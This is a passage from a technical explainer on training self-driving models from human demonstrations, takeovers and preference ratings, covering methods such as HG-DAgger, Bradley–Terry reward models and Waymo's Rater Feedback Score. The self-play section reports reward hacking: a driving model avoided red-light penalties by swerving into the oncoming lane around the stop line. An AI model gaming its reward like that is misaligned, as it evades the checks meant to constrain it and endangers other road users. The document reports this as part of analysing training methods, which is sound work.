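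Weighting keeps all the recordings but makes some count for more. Training then minimises

Σ wᵢ L(yᵢ, π_θ(oᵢ)) / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of demonstration i, and the other symbols are those of ordinary behaviour cloning. In the stop-line example, giving each full stop a weight of w and each roll a weight of 1 has these results:

| Weight of a full stop | Speed predicted with squared error | Share of stops when sampling |
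|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 m/s | 10% |
| 9 | 1.0 m/s | 50% |
| 81 | 0.2 m/s | 90% |
| Rolls removed | 0 m/s | 100% |

No finite weight makes the squared-error model stop the car. Large weights also waste data. If a hundred of a thousand demonstrations each get a weight of 81, they dominate the total, and the average is only about as precise as one from 123 equally weighted demonstrations. It also strongly reflects any quirks of those hundred drivers.

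A developer can instead weight each driver by estimated skill, for example by how rarely they break a rule or cause a near-miss. The estimate should come from checks like those above. If it measures how closely a driver resembles the others, the 90% who roll through stop signs will count as skilled. Skill should also be estimated separately for each situation, since someone who stops perfectly may merge badly.

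### Adding explicit penalties

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model drives in simulation, a formula scores the result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The formula can penalise speeding or crossing a stop line without stopping, even if many human drivers do both.

*Plan-R1* learns first from demonstrations and then through reinforcement learning with rules. It stayed within the speed limit in the scene where the two imitation planners sped. Its overall scores are more mixed. *DriveZero* gives it 87.7 out of 100 on a standard set of nuPlan scenes where other cars react, compared with 82.8 for Diffusion Planner, one of the two imitation planners. When the other cars replayed their recorded paths, *Plan-R1* scored 89.0 and Diffusion Planner scored 89.9.

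Xiaomi's team went further and removed the human paths. Its driving policy, DriveRL, starts from random behaviour and uses recordings only to set up scenes and destinations. Serious events such as a crash bring a penalty and end the run. At every other step, its reward is the product of six scores for safety, compliance and comfort, so high scores on some measures can't make up for a low score on another. If five scores are 1 and the sixth is 0.2, the product is 0.2, whereas the average would be 0.87.

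When the other cars followed their recorded paths, DriveRL scored 95.2 on the standard nuPlan scenes and 90.0 on a harder set, while the human recordings scored 93.5 and 86.0. The gap is much wider when the other cars react, but that comparison is unfair to the humans because their recorded driving cannot adjust when another car behaves differently.

DriveRL needs exact positions for everything around it, so the team trained a camera-only model, also called *DriveZero*, to copy its paths. On another benchmark, the version trained with extra simulated scenes scored slightly above the human drivers. The components show where the advantage came from:

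| Component | Human drivers | *DriveZero* with extra scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | 100 | 99.2 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 100 | 99.4 |
| Time to collision | 100 | 97.3 |
| Progress | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| Overall | 94.8 | 95.3 |

The model outscored human drivers by making more progress, but it did slightly worse on all three safety components. Whether it drove better depends on the reference standard.

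The team also trained smaller versions of the model on either human paths or DriveRL's paths. Those trained on human paths scored 93.9 overall, and those trained on DriveRL's paths scored 93.6. The score rose to 94.4 only when DriveRL also drove each scene towards alternative destinations, which recordings cannot supply. In this test, the benefit of replacing the human drivers came from variety rather than from better driving in the same situations.

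Xiaomi has run DriveRL on a small fleet in real traffic, but it has published a demonstration video and no crash or violation rates.

### Self-play without human driving

In self-play, copies of the same model drive all or most of the cars in a simulation and learn from how they interact. The model has no human habits to copy, so self-play is a good test of whether rolling stops come only from people.

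Sisask and colleagues rewarded their driving models for reaching waypoints and penalised collisions, leaving the road and running red lights, but they set no penalty for crossing stop lines because their map could not tell stop signs from yield signs. They examined 117 stop-sign violations in the CARLA simulator. In 62%, there was no other vehicle to give way to. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In 14%, it failed to stop and created a danger. The models had developed something close to the human habit of rolling through stop signs on their own, presumably because doing so at an empty junction carried no penalty and saved time.

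The car sometimes broke the rules without incurring the penalties they did set, which researchers call reward hacking. In about 16% of the red-light violations, it avoided the penalty by crossing into the oncoming lane to get around the stop line, which spanned only its own lane.

The model was also unreliable at giving way. In 63 staged meetings between a car on a main road and one on a side road, there were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. Hiding the stop lines from the model changed the outcome of only one meeting. When a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk, the model stopped in 39% of cases. Copies of one model can manage with such conventions because they share them, but a human driver on the main road would not expect the car on the side road to pull out.

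Self-play need not produce these failures. Gigaflow, an earlier and roughly ten times larger model also trained without human driving data, scored 93 out of 100 on a set of CARLA routes where the better of the Tartu models scored 30. Its stop-sign violation rate on those routes was 0.00. Sisask and colleagues could not tell from Gigaflow's paper exactly how it had handled stop lines in training.

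*SPACeR* (2025) warns that models which only maximise reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people, and uses a large model of human driving to keep them closer to human behaviour. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, show that a very small amount of human driving may be enough. They first trained a behaviour-cloning model, the anchor, on as little as ten minutes of recordings. They then ran self-play with the loss

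L(θ) = L_RL(θ) + λ E[D_KL(τ(·|o) ‖ π_θ(·|o))]

L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, and τ and π_θ are the anchor's and the model's probabilities for each action given the observation o. D_KL measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ, E averages this difference over the situations the model encounters, and λ sets the weight of that average. The researchers tested the models on 10,000 new scenes in which the other road users replayed recorded human paths.

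| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The anchor cut at-fault collisions by about two thirds, although the cars left the road roughly twice as often. Drives took 6.4 seconds on average with the anchor and 3.8 seconds under pure self-play, where cars hurried because the reward is worth less the later it arrives. On the 200 hardest scenes, the anchored models' at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. The replayed road users could not react, so these figures are weak evidence of how real drivers would respond to such a car.

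An anchor can also bring back the skew that self-play had removed. If the anchor rolls through the stop line 90% of the time, a model that does the same has a D_KL of zero there, while one that stops 99% of the time has a D_KL of about 3.8. The reward in this study covered only reaching the destination, collisions and leaving the road, so it would not have offset that pressure to roll. Thirty minutes of driving is only about 200 of the study's nine-second scenes, so a specialist could check them one by one, which would be impossible with 52 days of recordings.

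Some rules are easier to turn into a penalty than others. A full stop is fairly simple to define from speed and position, provided the map identifies stop signs and the car cannot avoid the penalty by driving round the stop line. Giving way is harder, and Sisask and colleagues report that they have not found a general way to calculate whether a car gave way. They suggest learning such behaviour from human data, so carefully checked demonstrations are most useful for the rules that are hardest to define.

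## Learning from drivers who take over

A recorded takeover shows the model how to recover from a situation that ordinary demonstrations rarely contain. But the recording does not show what the driver objected to or when the problem began, and methods that learn from takeovers mostly rely on assumptions about both.

### What a takeover leaves out

Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, studied why people take over by giving 17 Porsche employees a car for a week of commuting. The car controlled its speed but not its steering, and the participants explained each intervention aloud. They intervened about once every 100 seconds, most often because they wanted the car to drive differently, such as faster through a bend. At other times the car had encountered something it was not designed to handle, such as a red light, or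 had wrong map or sensor information.

Drivers often take over for reasons other than dissatisfaction with the system. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers of driver-assistance systems by 364 drivers. They analyzed 6,206 of these after excluding those in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, and those whose context was unclear.

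The correction also starts late. In 2,031 of these takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged. A model that copies the whole recording therefore also copies the seconds when the driver was still getting out of danger.

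The human's action is also not always better than the machine's. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot and tended to step in when its progress stalled. Their actions were better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, by the researchers' reference measure. Driving may be different, since most adults have far more practice at it than at operating a robot.

Driving without a takeover is just as hard to interpret, because a driver who does not step in may be distracted or too trusting rather than satisfied. In the commuting study, 13 of the 17 drivers said they were satisfied when they were not intervening, three were neutral and one was dissatisfied. Some drivers evidently put up with driving they did not like, even though the researchers had told them to intervene whenever they wished.

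### HG-DAgger

The method of Kelly and colleagues, HG-DAgger, has four steps:

1. Train a first model by behaviour cloning on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let the model drive until the supervising expert judges that the car has entered an unsafe state and takes control.
3. Record the expert's actions until the car is safe again, then return control to the model.
4. Add these recordings to all the earlier data, retrain the model and repeat.

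An older method, DAgger, switches control between the person and the model at random. Kelly and colleagues argue that this makes the controls seem to lag, so people steer less naturally. They tested the methods with a real car and simulated obstacles. The HG-DAgger model had no collisions and never left the road, the DAgger model had one collision and left the road once, and the behaviour-cloning model had one collision and left the road six times. They warn that they ran too few test drives to draw firm conclusions.

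HG-DAgger relies on the expert to recognise danger and react quickly, and Kelly and colleagues say it is unsuitable where people cannot do this. When the driver takes over late, as with the late braking at the stop sign, the model learns only the emergency correction.

Late takeovers could also distort HG-DAgger's measure of risk. The method trains several networks and records how much they disagree at each takeover. It uses the average from the last quarter of takeovers as the limit beyond which a situation counts as risky. Disagreement probably grows as the car's situation gets more dangerous, so late takeovers would set the limit too high.

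Even if the driver reacts perfectly, HG-DAgger may teach a model to recover from trouble without teaching it to avoid trouble. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a counterexample like the following. Suppose a model can go left into trouble or right to safety, and the expert takes over each time it goes left and shows the way out. A model that always goes left and then recovers perfectly matches every recorded correction, so its error on them is zero.

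### Expert Intervention Learning

Spencer and colleagues' own method also learns from the driving before the takeover. It sorts each run into three groups. The model's driving counts as "good enough" until shortly before the takeover, the last stretch counts as "bad", and the expert's actions are examples to copy. The model then learns a cost Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, and always chooses the action with the lowest cost. Training penalises it for breaking any of these conditions:

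| Group | Condition |
|---|---|
| Good enough | Q(s, a) ≤ B |
| Bad | Q(s, a) > B |
| Expert's action a | Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′ |

B is a fixed threshold, which the researchers set to zero. The first two conditions train the model to avoid situations where the driver has to take over, which HG-DAgger's training does not do.

The researchers tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car. They marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad because the car planned its path 15 steps (about 3 m) ahead. The method needed 311 steps of expert control to learn a right turn without collisions, compared with 223 for HG-DAgger. But its final steering was smoother, with a jerkiness score of 0.0135, compared with 0.0217 for HG-DAgger and 0.0114 for the human driver.

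The method assumes that the driver takes over as soon as the car stops driving acceptably. If the car starts drifting four seconds before the driver takes over, and the developer marks only the last second as bad, training treats the first three seconds of drifting as acceptable. Marking the last four seconds as bad would fix this case, but when a driver takes over promptly, it would mark several seconds of good driving as bad.

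The expert must also be consistent. In a simulated racing game, Spencer and colleagues used an expert program that often scored similar-looking situations very differently. With this expert, both Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger stopped improving, and more takeovers of the same kind would not have helped.

*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) replaces the fixed window with a model of when people intervene. It also learns from the moments when they don't, so it is especially important to know whether the supervisor was paying attention.

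### Asking drivers how late they were

Zhu and colleagues directly account for late takeovers by assuming that the expert driver adds up the model's recent errors and takes over when the total passes an intervention threshold, α. If each step of a drift adds 0.3 to the total, a driver with a threshold of 1 takes over at the fourth step and one with a threshold of 3 at the eleventh. A single serious error can pass either threshold immediately.

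Drivers can't report such a threshold precisely, so the researchers asked them to choose one of four levels for each takeover:

| Level | State of the car at the takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | It has made a minor mistake, such as slowing slightly |
| 2 | It will crash within ten steps, has slowed substantially or has missed a clear opportunity |
| 3 | It will crash or leave the road unless someone acts immediately |
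| 4 | It has already crashed, or the driver cannot prevent a crash |

The drivers' threshold levels determine which stretches of driving the method can compare. If a driver with a threshold of 3 took over, the errors before that takeover must have been worse than those in any stretch that a driver with a threshold of 1 let pass. If the driver with a threshold of 1 took over and the driver with a threshold of 3 did not, the method can't rank the two stretches, because the more tolerant driver may have let worse errors pass than those that made the stricter driver take over.

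From these comparisons the method learns a cost c for each action, using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired choices. The researchers also added random noise to the expert's actions and trained the cost to match the size of the noise. Without this step the method failed almost completely. Finally, they trained the driving model π to minimise

c(s, π(s))² + ‖π(s) − a*‖²

plus a term that keeps the model's parameters small. The first part applies in every situation s and discourages costly actions. The second applies only where an expert drove, and rewards matching the expert's action a*.

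People supervised the model in three simple traffic simulations. The termination rate below is the share of runs that ended with the car colliding, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side of it.

| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Learned cost with delay levels | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

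On the highway, the car trained with Expert Intervention Learning was the fastest, but it crashed or drove off the road every time. That would be expected if it had learned to treat the seconds before late takeovers as good driving.

The quality of the delay labels made a large difference. The researchers gave drivers a target level of delay and raised it as the model improved. Using that target as the label, instead of the level the driver reported, raised the highway termination rate from 0.34 to 0.58. Some of the method's advantage also came from extra runs without a supervisor. Without those runs, the rate was 0.50, still well below HG-DAgger's 0.85.

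A separate test isolated the effect of delay. A program acted as the expert because the task used Humanoid, a simulated body too complex for people to control. With equal amounts of expert data, HG-DAgger's average reward was 4,165 with low delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with high delays.

These results are good evidence that late takeovers can harm training, but weak evidence of how much they harm a real driving model. The traffic simulator is two-dimensional, and its other cars sometimes get stuck and crash into each other, so even an expert cannot complete every run. People may also wait longer to take over in a simulator, where nobody can get hurt. The labels also depend on hindsight, and a driver who never noticed a mistake cannot report reacting late to it.

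### Moving the correction earlier

Ren and colleagues corrected for drivers' delay in taking over without asking drivers anything. They used 11,162 takeovers from cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. For each moment in the six seconds before a takeover, they generated alternative paths, including the driver's correction moved 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier and variations on the model's own plans. A second network scored the paths, and if the best one scored clearly higher than the recorded path, it became the training target instead. They replaced about a third of the targets this way.

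Starting the same correction sooner would not have been safe. On a sharply curved ramp, some of the resulting paths left the road because the driver had steered for a point further along the bend.

The researchers tested the models on 587 reconstructed scenes from other takeovers. A run succeeded if the model produced valid paths and did not hit anything.

| Training | All scenes | Another car cuts in | Left turn across traffic |
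|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning from takeovers | 70.9% | 86.9% | 42.6% |
| Copying the recordings | 75.3% | 84.9% | 63.8% |
| Corrected targets | 81.6% | 92.7% | 72.3% |

Copying the recordings helped overall but made the model slightly worse when another car cut in, a difference of only about five scenes. In a further test, shifts of up to 1.5 seconds gave an overall success rate of 75.9%, and adding shifts of 2 and 2.5 seconds raised it to 81.5%. The improvement would make sense if many drivers had been about two seconds late, but the researchers did not measure their delays.

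Assuming that the driver was always right also gave worse results. *TakeAD* (2025) trains a model on expert takeovers using a method that favours preferred driving over rejected driving. When Ren and colleagues trained their scoring network on similar pairs, with the recorded takeover always preferred, its success rate was 76.3%, compared with 81.4% for their own version on the same scenes. In all these tests, the surrounding traffic followed its recorded paths, and the success measure did not account for traffic law.

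Showing the supervisor the path the model is about to take can also reduce delay, because the supervisor can step in before the mistake happens. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) do this in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*. Their method then assumes that the same correction would also be right at the next few points on the predicted path. This teaches the model about dangers it has not yet reached, but the assumption becomes less reliable further ahead. For example, gentle braking may be right 40 m from a parked van but useless at 5 m.

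### Voluntary and necessary takeovers

A model should not learn in the same way from a takeover that corrects a dangerous mistake and one made because the driver prefers faster cornering. For a system with defined limits, a takeover is necessary when the car has reached one of them. A model meant to handle the whole drive needs a broader definition. In that case, a takeover is necessary if the car would otherwise have crashed, broken the law or failed to complete the manoeuvre. A takeover is voluntary if the driving was acceptable but the driver wanted something else.

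| Example | Type | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The car does not brake for a pedestrian | Necessary | Train on it, after correcting for delay |
| The car reads a 50 km/h sign as 80 km/h | Necessary | Correct the perception error |
| The driver wants to take a bend faster | Voluntary | Use it for personal settings, within the law |
| The driver turns off to buy petrol | Neither | Leave it out |

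Voluntary takeovers are probably harder to learn from. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) reports that drivers' responses varied more when the takeover was optional.

Automatically sorting takeovers can discard important ones. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checks whether other road users behaved in ways that did not appear in the model's training. If none behaved that way, it classes the takeover as "casual" and discards it. This would discard a takeover where the driver braked because the car was about to run a stop sign at an empty junction.

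### A car that learns its driver's preferences

The best evidence on learning from voluntary takeovers comes from *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026). In a moving simulator, 43 people drove a 4.5 km rural road while a system controlled the car's speed. They first used a fixed version, then one that adjusted its speed at each point on the road after every drive.

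The researchers assumed that drivers react late and then overreact. To correct for lateness, they stretched each pedal intervention backwards along the road:

d′ = d − α(dₙ − d)

Here d is a point in the takeover, dₙ is the point where it ended, and α is the stretch factor, set to 0.5 (not the threshold that Zhu and colleagues call α). If a takeover ran from 100 m to 140 m, its start moves to 100 − 0.5 × 40 = 80 m. The point at 120 m moves to 110 m, and the end stays at 140 m. The start could move by at most the distance driven in three seconds, or about 67 m at 80 km/h.

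To correct for drivers' overreaction, researchers averaged the driver's speed with the system's and smoothed the result. If the system drove at 70 km/h and the driver at 80, the system would aim for about 75 on the next drive. A driver who still wanted 80 could press the pedal again.

| Measure | Fixed system | Adaptive system |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speed (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
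| Share of driving time with a pedal intervention | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| Share with any intervention, including a changed speed setting | 54.7% | 23.0% |

General satisfaction rose by about 0.7 standard deviations of the differences between each person's two scores, and 34 of the 43 participants rated the adaptive system higher. Pedal use fell by about one standard deviation.

Everyone tried the adaptive system second, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The last row also makes the system look slightly better than it was, because a speed setting it had already learned no longer counted as an intervention. The system also learned accidental interventions, which drivers found irritating to undo.

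None of these measures concerns safety. The fixed system never exceeded the speed limit, but the adaptive one could if its driver had done so. With the adaptive system, a driver who habitually speeds would be more satisfied and intervene less, but would break the law more often. A developer who used falling takeover rates as evidence of better driving would count this as an improvement.

### Checking takeover data

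**Reaction times.** To measure reaction time, the developer needs a starting point that does not depend on the driver, such as the moment when time to collision first falls below three seconds or the planned path first crosses a solid line. The reaction time runs from then until the driver first moves a pedal or the wheel. The logged time when the system switched off is a less reliable end point. Wang and Zhou found that 65.6% of drivers who braked or steered had begun before it, though usually by only a fraction of a second.

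The whole distribution of takeover delays matters more than the average. Wang and Zhou cite earlier research in which drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when the situation was not urgent. Shifting every correction by the average delay would move some much too far and others not far enough. Plotting separate distributions for each driver, and for the beginning and end of a shift, can reveal whether a driver is slow or tired.

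Supervisors' takeover rates can be compared only if they drive the same routes at similar times with the same version of the model. Suppose one supervisor takes over 12 times in 1,000 km and another takes over 30 times in the same distance. The second supervisor's rate is 2.5 times as high, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.3 to 4.9, so the difference is probably not due to chance. The first supervisor may be missing mistakes, or the second may be nervous. Counting takeovers separately for each place helps, because drivers in the commuting study tended to intervene repeatedly at a few spots.

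To find out whether a takeover was necessary, the developer can simulate the scene from just before the driver acted, with the model still driving. The difficulty is deciding how other road users should behave. If they follow their recorded paths, they cannot react to the model, and some of those paths were themselves reactions to the driver's takeover. If they respond freely, they may never do what alarmed the driver. Zhou and colleagues therefore mix recorded and reactive behaviour.

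The replay should run each scene many times with small changes, such as the car ahead braking harder. If the model crashes in 30 of 100 plausible versions, the driver was right to take over even if the original scene would have ended safely. The replay should also check for traffic violations, or it will class the takeover at the empty stop sign as unnecessary.

Reaction times and replays cover only the mistakes that drivers acted on. To find the others, the developer can take random clips from driving without takeovers and mix in clips that end just before a takeover. Reviewers then judge whether the driver should have stepped in, without knowing which kind of clip they are watching.

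Suppose a fleet records 500 takeovers and 100,000 uneventful stretches, and reviewers find a mistake in 6 of 300 uneventful stretches chosen at random. That implies about 2,000 mistakes without a takeover, four times the number of takeovers, although the sample is small and the true figure could be anywhere from about 700 to 4,300. If the car records the driver, the footage can help show whether they were looking at the road. If they were looking elsewhere, the stretch should not count as approval. If they were watching and did nothing, they may have trusted the car to recover. Or they may share a habit, such as rolling through stop signs, in which case the guideline for supervising drivers needs a rule that the car must stop.

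## Learning from comparisons and ratings of driving

Developers can ask people to judge driving directly by comparing or rating it, whereas after a takeover they have to guess what the driver objected to. A training method must then turn thousands of these judgments into a single scale of good and bad driving, and its assumptions affect whose preferences the model learns.

### How choices become a reward

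Most methods use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each drive a score r, called its reward, and assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring drive A to drive B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal rewards give each option a 50% probability of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the option with the higher reward a 73% probability, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 10 of 14 annotators prefer A, the best-fitting difference for that pair alone is ln(10/4), or about 0.92.

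The developer calculates the reward from features of the drive, such as its following distance, so that drives nobody has compared can also be scored. The annotators' choices determine how much each feature counts. Suppose every pair shows the same trip driven in two ways. One car leaves an extra second behind the vehicle ahead, and the other arrives slightly sooner. Let w be the net reward for the longer gap. Most annotators choose the longer gap 70% of the time, but one impatient annotator always chooses the quicker car.

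| Share of comparisons from the impatient annotator | Overall share choosing the longer gap | Learned weight w |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | +0.85 |
| 10% | 63% | +0.53 |
| 40% | 42% | −0.32 |

Above about 29%, the weight turns negative and the model earns more reward for following closely. One person will rarely label that much of a whole dataset, but they might well label 40% of the motorway clips recorded at night. A developer can check for this by refitting the weights with each annotator left out in turn.

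*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model, including that preferences never form cycles and that it doesn't matter which annotator answered. Checks for repeats, order and cycles can test some of these assumptions. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) attributes the randomness in the formula to annotators' personal biases, which must follow a particular bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. As with numerical labels, fitting the model cannot separate a bias shared by all annotators from the reward itself.

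*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when annotators want different things, the model in effect ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that adds up how often each option beats the others. Suppose a car can go, stop or creep forward at a junction. 60% of annotators rank going first, stopping second and creeping last, while 40% rank stopping first, creeping second and going last. The model then ranks stopping highest, even though most annotators prefer going.

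| Option | Share preferring it to the other two options | Borda total |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 40% over going, 100% over creeping | 1.4 |
| Go | 60% over stopping, 60% over creeping | 1.2 |
| Creep | 0% over stopping, 40% over going | 0.4 |

If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, stopping gets the highest reward, although 60% of them rank going first. The fitted model predicts that about 58% would choose stopping over going, but only 40% do. Without the clips of creeping, going would have gotten the higher reward. The developer's choice of alternatives can therefore determine what the model learns, even if every annotator answers honestly.

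Pooled pairwise comparisons cannot reveal groups of annotators with different preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that recovering the mix of preferences in a varied group requires rankings of three or more options. Storing each annotator's identity also helps, because the developer can fit separate weights for anyone who has made enough comparisons.

### What the Reasonable Crowd found

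Helou and colleagues created 576 simulated drives through 92 scenarios for *The Reasonable Crowd*. Sixty-five annotators on Amazon's crowdwork platform made 40,560 judgments on 1,682 pairs of drives, about 24 per pair. The annotators had to report more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America and pass a test of easy comparisons.

The researchers measured agreement on each pair as

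a = |n₁ − n₂| / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of annotators who chose each drive. A 10-to-4 split scores 6/14, or 0.43. The table shows how many pairs fell into each range, and how often three models picked the drive that the researchers had labelled as more reasonable.

| Agreement a | Pairs | Random forest | Logistic regression | Hand-written rules, with a decision tree for ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
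| 0 to 0.2 | 180 | 60.9% | 54.3% | 57.4% |
| Above 0.2, to 0.4 | 146 | 65.2% | 65.3% | 66.2% |
| Above 0.4, to 0.6 | 325 | 75.7% | 70.6% | 72.4% |
| Above 0.6, to 0.8 | 268 | 82.7% | 80.8% | 75.4% |
| Above 0.8 | 763 | 93.3% | 90.4% | 86.8% |

This measure does not correct for chance. If fourteen people chose by tossing coins, it would average 0.21, and they would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 4 about 18% of the time. The researchers still scored the drives with the Bradley–Terry model and labelled the higher-scoring drive in every pair as more reasonable, so an evenly split pair counts as much as a unanimous one. Some of the models' errors at the top of the table are therefore probably not errors.

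Experts wrote the rulebook, a ranked list of 14 rules, without seeing the data. The learned models used the same rules but estimated how much each violation mattered by fitting the annotators' choices. The rulebook agreed with the labels on 78.9% of the pairs it could rank. When a small decision tree settled the 118 pairs it could not rank, its overall accuracy was 78.4%. Logistic regression scored 79.1%, and the random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 82.3%. The median annotator agreed with the labels 84.1% of the time. The models' scores had margins of error of two to three points, so learning from 40,560 judgments gave little or no advantage over careful rule-writing. But the scenarios had no traffic lights, stop signs or cyclists, and writing rules for a wider range of situations would be harder.

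The videos did not always show clearly whether the car had hit something, which Helou and colleagues say reduced the quality of the annotations. About 14% of pairs contained a collision. An annotator who cannot see the impact may prefer the drive in which it happened, and the learned reward will then penalize collisions too little. The simulator detects collisions, so a developer can list every pair in which the majority preferred a drive with a collision to one without, and review those pairs by hand.

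Learned models can also misjudge safety even when most annotators judge it correctly. In one pair of drives, the car hit a pedestrian in one and a vehicle in the other. Of 34 annotators, 29 preferred the drive in which the car hit the vehicle, but logistic regression and the random forest both ranked the drive in which it hit the pedestrian higher. The rulebook rules out this error because it ranks collisions with pedestrians as worse than anything else.

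Another pair revealed a weakness in the rulebook. One car passed much too close to a vehicle on its right, while the other strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 annotators preferred the second, but the rulebook ranked it lower because any driving on the wrong side counts as worse than a close pass.

*ScenicRules* (2026) describes how to make such corrections automatically. A program tries swapping the priorities of two groups of rules, keeps the swap that most improves agreement with human choices, and repeats until no swap helps. If the choices came from videos that hid collisions, the program could move the collision rules down the list. A developer should therefore lock the rank of the safety rules before running it.

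### What Waymo's rubric implies

A score can show how much better one path is than another if the points have a consistent meaning. For WOD-E2E, Waymo's dataset of rare situations, a model generates up to 64 paths for each scene, and software narrows them to a varied set, usually fewer than 12. Annotators pick three, at least one of which must be good. Xu and colleagues write that each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Annotators may deduct more if a path has several faults.

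| Faults in the path | Score before any extra deduction |
|---|---|
| Needless braking | 9 |
| Needless braking and slow progress | 8 |
| One safety fault, such as a near-miss | 8 |
| One safety fault and one legal fault | 6 |
| One fault of each of the five kinds | 2 |

Two minor faults lower the score as much as one safety fault, so a hesitant path and a near-miss can both score 8. A path with a safety fault and a legal fault can still score 6, which Xu and colleagues describe as the minimum for a safe and feasible path. Annotators may well give such a path a lower score, but then the result depends on their discretion rather than the rubric.

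Song, Li and colleagues (2025) complained in *DriveCritic* that without a public rubric nobody could tell what separates a 7 from an 8. The published rubric partly answers this complaint, but an 8 still does not show whether the path lost points for being dangerous or merely slow. Storing each deduction separately would fix that and let a developer change the weights later without collecting new ratings.

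Neither the paper nor its CVPR 2026 supplement reports inter-annotator agreement, so it is unclear whether a second annotator would give the same path an 8 or a 6. Annotators also rate only the generated candidate paths. If none of these stops fully at a stop sign, annotators cannot reward one that does.

### Calculating the Rater Feedback Score

The Rater Feedback Score compares a model's planned path with the three rated ones, 3 and 5 seconds into the future. At each time, the score from a path rated s is

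s × 0.1^max(max(Δ_long/τ_long, Δ_lat/τ_lat) − 1, 0)

Δ_long and Δ_lat are the plan's lengthwise and sideways distances from the rated path, and τ_long and τ_lat are the corresponding tolerances. A plan within both tolerances gets the full rating. Beyond them, the score falls by a factor of ten each time the error grows by the size of the tolerance.

If the rated path starts at 11 m/s (about 25 mph) or more, the tolerances are 4 m lengthwise and 1 m sideways at 3 seconds, and 7.2 m and 1.8 m at 5 seconds. They shrink at lower speeds, down to half these values below 1.4 m/s. For a path rated 8 at the higher speed, a purely lengthwise miss at 3 seconds has this effect:

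| Lengthwise miss | Calculation | Score at 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 m or less | 8 × 0.1⁰ | 8.0 |
| 4.4 m | 8 × 0.1^0.1 | 6.4 |
| 6.0 m | 8 × 0.1^0.5 | 2.5 |
| 8.0 m | 8 × 0.1¹ | 0.8 |

The calculation takes the best score from the three rated paths at 3 seconds and at 5 seconds, averages the two scores, and raises any average below 4 to 4. A plan that scores 2.5 at 3 seconds and 8 at 5 seconds averages about 5.3. One that scores 2.5 and then 0.8 averages about 1.7, which is raised to 4.

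The tolerances are loose for a stop sign. If the rated path begins at 11 m/s and stops at the line within five seconds, a plan that stops 7 m past the line, inside the junction, can get the same score as long as it is within 4 m of the rated path at 3 seconds.

The floor of 4 hides differences among bad plans. In one of Waymo's examples, the model turns right where all three rated paths turn left, and it scores 4. Suppose two models each match a path rated 10 in 90 scenes out of 100. In the other ten, one model stops too early and the other drives into a pedestrian. If all of these plans receive the floor score, both models average 9.4. The score agrees fairly well with simulated results for the rated paths, but that does not help to rank plans far from all of them.

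Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the web page for its public challenge, defines the score slightly differently. This version matches the plan to the closest rated path instead of the one that yields the best score, and applies the floor only to plans outside every tolerance region. Taken literally, this means a plan that exactly follows a path rated 2 scores 2, which is lower than the 4 given to a plan outside every tolerance region. Anyone comparing published scores should check which version the code uses.

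The floor matters even more if the score is also a training reward. Xu and colleagues report that Poutine, a model trained with the score as its reward, scored 7.99, while AutoVLA, whose reward was distance from a recorded path, scored 7.56, though the two also trained on different data. Both used a form of reinforcement learning that compares several plans for the same scene and reinforces the better ones. If the reward includes the floor and every plan for a scene scores 4, the model learns nothing from that scene, even though it may drive worst there.

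### Training planners directly on preferences

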